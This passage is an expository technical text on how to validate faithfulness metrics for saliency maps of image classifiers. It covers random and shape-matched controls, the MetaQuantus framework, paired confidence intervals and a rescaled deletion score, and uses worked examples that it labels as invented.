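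The bird dataset has a related limitation. Its networks were trained on birds with missing parts, so it shows how a metric behaves when removing parts doesn't produce unfamiliar inputs. Most image classifiers aren't trained this way.

A metric's failure on artificial images is more informative than its success. If it ranks noise above a correct map when the task is easy, researchers have little reason to trust it on harder ones. If it ranks the maps correctly, they still need to check the controls on the photographs they care about.

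### Measuring the distance from random

On photographs, where there is no oracle, one option is to measure how far a metric separates real methods from random pixel selection. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* does this. It rescales each metric's scores so that the real methods run from 0 to 1, and takes the distance between their average and the score for random selection:

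distance = | average of the real methods − random |

It compares three ways of altering pixels with its own metric, which uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint the map's top-ranked 10% to 50% of the image as the classifier's second-choice class. The metric then checks whether the classifier predicts that class.

| Metric | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
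| Deleting pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blurring pixels | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Repainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Repainting has the largest distance on the three convolutional networks and about the same distance as blurring on the transformer. But the formula doesn't account for the direction of the difference. If the real methods average 0.3 and random selection scores 0.8, the distance is 0.5, which looks excellent even though random selection scored higher.

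The distance also depends on how close the real methods' scores are to each other. Suppose three methods score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and random selection scores 0.49. After rescaling, the methods average 0.5 and random selection is at −0.5, so the distance is 1.0, although the original gap was only 0.02.

The repainting metric may have a built-in advantage in this comparison. Stable Diffusion repaints isolated pixels poorly, so the metric uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Random selection still scatters these patches, which leaves little room to paint a recognisable object. A smooth map selects a connected region, where a recognisable object is easier to paint. This may partly explain why Grad-CAM or FullGrad scores best on the convolutional networks under this metric, whereas SmoothGrad scores best under the other three metrics.

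The metric also includes a weight that penalises random maps. When repainting changes the classifier's answer, the metric computes a new map for the repainted image and measures how much of its top region lies either in the repainted area or in the top region of the original map for the new class. If each map is drawn at random and its top region covers 10% of the image, the expected overlap is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, so a random map loses about four fifths of its score even when the repainting changes the answer. A centred blob is the same every time, so it overlaps completely and loses nothing. A blob or a borrowed heatmap would therefore have been a more demanding control than a random map.

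In a user study with 22 participants, people strongly preferred the maps that scored higher on the repainting metric. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, and the paper takes it as a sign that faithfulness and plausibility can go together. The preference doesn't show that the classifiers used the highlighted regions.

### Resilience to noise and reactivity to disruption

Hedström and colleagues developed a framework called MetaQuantus that needs neither an oracle nor an uninformative map. It tests a metric for two properties:

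- Noise resilience means that the metric's scores stay much the same after a small disturbance that leaves the predicted class unchanged.
- Adversary reactivity means that the scores change, and get worse, after a disturbance large enough to change the predicted class.

The disturbance can affect the image or the network's weights. In one setting for images, the small disturbance adds random values between −0.001 and 0.001, and the large one adds random values between 0 and 1.

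Each property has two measures. One compares the distribution of scores before and after the disturbance, using the p-value of a statistical test. The other is based on rankings. The metric should rank the saliency methods in the same order after a small disturbance and give worse scores after a large one. The final score is the average of the four measures, and higher is better.

On ImageNet, when the disturbance affected the image, pixel flipping scored 0.518 and 0.707 on the two resilience measures and 0.691 and 0.574 on the two reactivity measures, for an average of 0.623. When the disturbance affected the weights, the average of the same four measures was 0.774, which brought the overall score to 0.698. The other faithfulness metric, which correlates map values with changes in the model's output, scored 0.480 overall.

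The scale is easy to misread because even a perfectly resilient metric would usually get about 0.5 on the p-value measure, which makes its highest realistic total about 0.875. If a small disturbance has no systematic effect on the metric, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average about 0.5.

A metric could also get close to that total by ignoring the saliency map and returning the model's confidence in the original class. Tiny noise hardly changes this confidence, while a disturbance that changes the predicted class lowers it. Every saliency method gets the same score, so their order stays the same if the software breaks ties consistently. This metric could get about 0.875, more than any of the ten real metrics scored on ImageNet.

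Hedström and colleagues state that reliability doesn't imply validity, and the published results illustrate why. Pixel flipping was the better of the two faithfulness metrics, but Stassin and colleagues found that noise ranked well on it with a ResNet-50. The model randomisation test scored almost the same (0.697), and freshly drawn noise passes it too. The framework is useful for rejecting metrics with erratic scores, but the remaining metrics still need to be tested on uninformative maps.

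### A procedure for validating a metric

No single test covers all of these problems, but a combination covers most of them.

1. Create artificial images with textured backgrounds and a planted feature that determines the class. Train a network on them, and use new images that differ only in that feature to check that the network relies on it.
2. Score the oracle map, shifted copies of it, and several uninformative maps. These should include random pixels, an edge filter, a centred blob and a near-constant map such as Half-CAM. They should also include a shape-matched control, made by moving each real heatmap or borrowing one from another image.
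3. Repeat the test with at least two fill values that are likely to fail in different ways, such as black and blur, and report the results separately.
4. Score the same uninformative maps on the real photographs, using the network that people want to explain.
5. Compare each real map with its control on the same image, and report a confidence interval for the average difference.

The paired comparison is important because some images are much easier to disrupt than others. Here are invented deletion scores for five images.

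| Image | Random | Method | Random minus method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

The separate 95% intervals are about 0.21 to 0.79 for random and 0.16 to 0.76 for the method, so they overlap almost completely. But the method scores better than random on every image, and the interval for the paired difference is 0.02 to 0.06. A reader who saw only the separate intervals would miss this consistent advantage.

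An interval computed over images describes one trained network, so researchers need several training runs to support a claim about a type of network. Bin Zaqy and Bent trained a gaze-estimation network five times and compared two versions of Grad-CAM within each run. Deleting the highest-ranked 10% of pixels moved the predicted gaze by an average of 6.50 degrees with the first version and 4.52 degrees with the second, and the first version produced the larger shift in all five runs.

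### A rescaled deletion score

With an oracle and a random control, a researcher can put the deletion score on a more meaningful scale:

rescaled score = (random − method) / (random − oracle)

A rescaled score of 0 is chance level, 1 matches the oracle, and a negative score is worse than chance. In the original four-patch example, the order B, A, C, D has a deletion score of 0.40. A random order scores 0.50 and the true order scores 0.375, so the rescaled score is (0.50 − 0.40) / (0.50 − 0.375), or 0.8.

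If we add the rule that the score falls to 0 once the blanked area splits, the order B, A, C, D still scores 0.40 and the oracle still scores 0.375, but random drops to 0.406.

| Order | Raw score | Rescaled, all random orders | Rescaled, shape-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (oracle) | 0.375 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B, A, C, D | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| D, B, A, C | 0.35 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The shape-matched control averages the scores of the eight orders that keep the blanked area in one piece, which gives 0.50. With this control, the order B, A, C, D scores 0.8 again. The order D, B, A, C scores above 1 with either control, so the metric ranks it above the true order. A better control can't fix that, so a score clearly above 1 suggests a problem with the metric.

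The rescaled score should be reported with the gap between random and oracle, because a small gap makes the ratio meaningless. If random scores 0.50, the oracle 0.49 and the method 0.48, the rescaled score is 2, but the differences could easily be noise. It's also safer to average the raw scores across images before dividing, because otherwise a few images with almost no gap can dominate the result. A researcher can estimate a confidence interval for the ratio by repeatedly resampling the images with replacement and recomputing it.

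*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a different rescaling for models that process both images and text. It sets the intact input to 1 and the fully altered input to 0, which makes curves from different inputs easier to compare. But it doesn't show where chance or the best possible order would fall on that scale, so a score of 0.4 could be good or bad.

It also prevents each deletion curve from rising by replacing every value with the lowest so far. For example, the curve 1.0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.5, 0 becomes 1.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0, and its area shrinks from 0.475 to 0.275. If an unnatural input causes a brief early drop, this step makes the drop permanent. Scattered removal can cause most of its drop early, so a random control would be especially useful here.

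### Reading the results across fills

These invented scores show how the parts of the procedure work together on planted images.

| Map | Black fill | Blurred fill |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Method | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| The method's heatmaps, moved | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Random pixels | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Rescaled score against random pixels | −1.5 | 0.63 |
| Rescaled score against moved heatmaps | 0.50 | 0.57 |

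With black fill and random pixels as the only control, the method looks much worse than chance. The other three rescaled scores are between 0.50 and 0.63, so the method does find relevant regions. The odd result probably comes from false edges around scattered black pixels. If the moved heatmaps had also scored 0.31 and 0.33, the oracle would still have shown that the metric can detect a good map, and the problem would be the method.

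The rescaled score can't be computed on real photographs because there is no oracle. The best method in the comparison can replace the oracle, as long as the result is labelled as relative to that method. On the breast scans that Poolpol and colleagues tested with attention masking, HiResCAM's deletion score of 0.417 was 54% of the way from random (0.512) to Grad-CAM (0.336), which tied for the best score.

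With black patches, the same calculation gives HiResCAM −33%, but the gap between random and the best method was only 0.009. The 95% intervals for random (0.348 to 0.363) and the best method (0.340 to 0.353) overlap, so the percentage means very little. With attention masking, the intervals for random (0.479 to 0.546) and Grad-CAM (0.314 to 0.358) were far apart.
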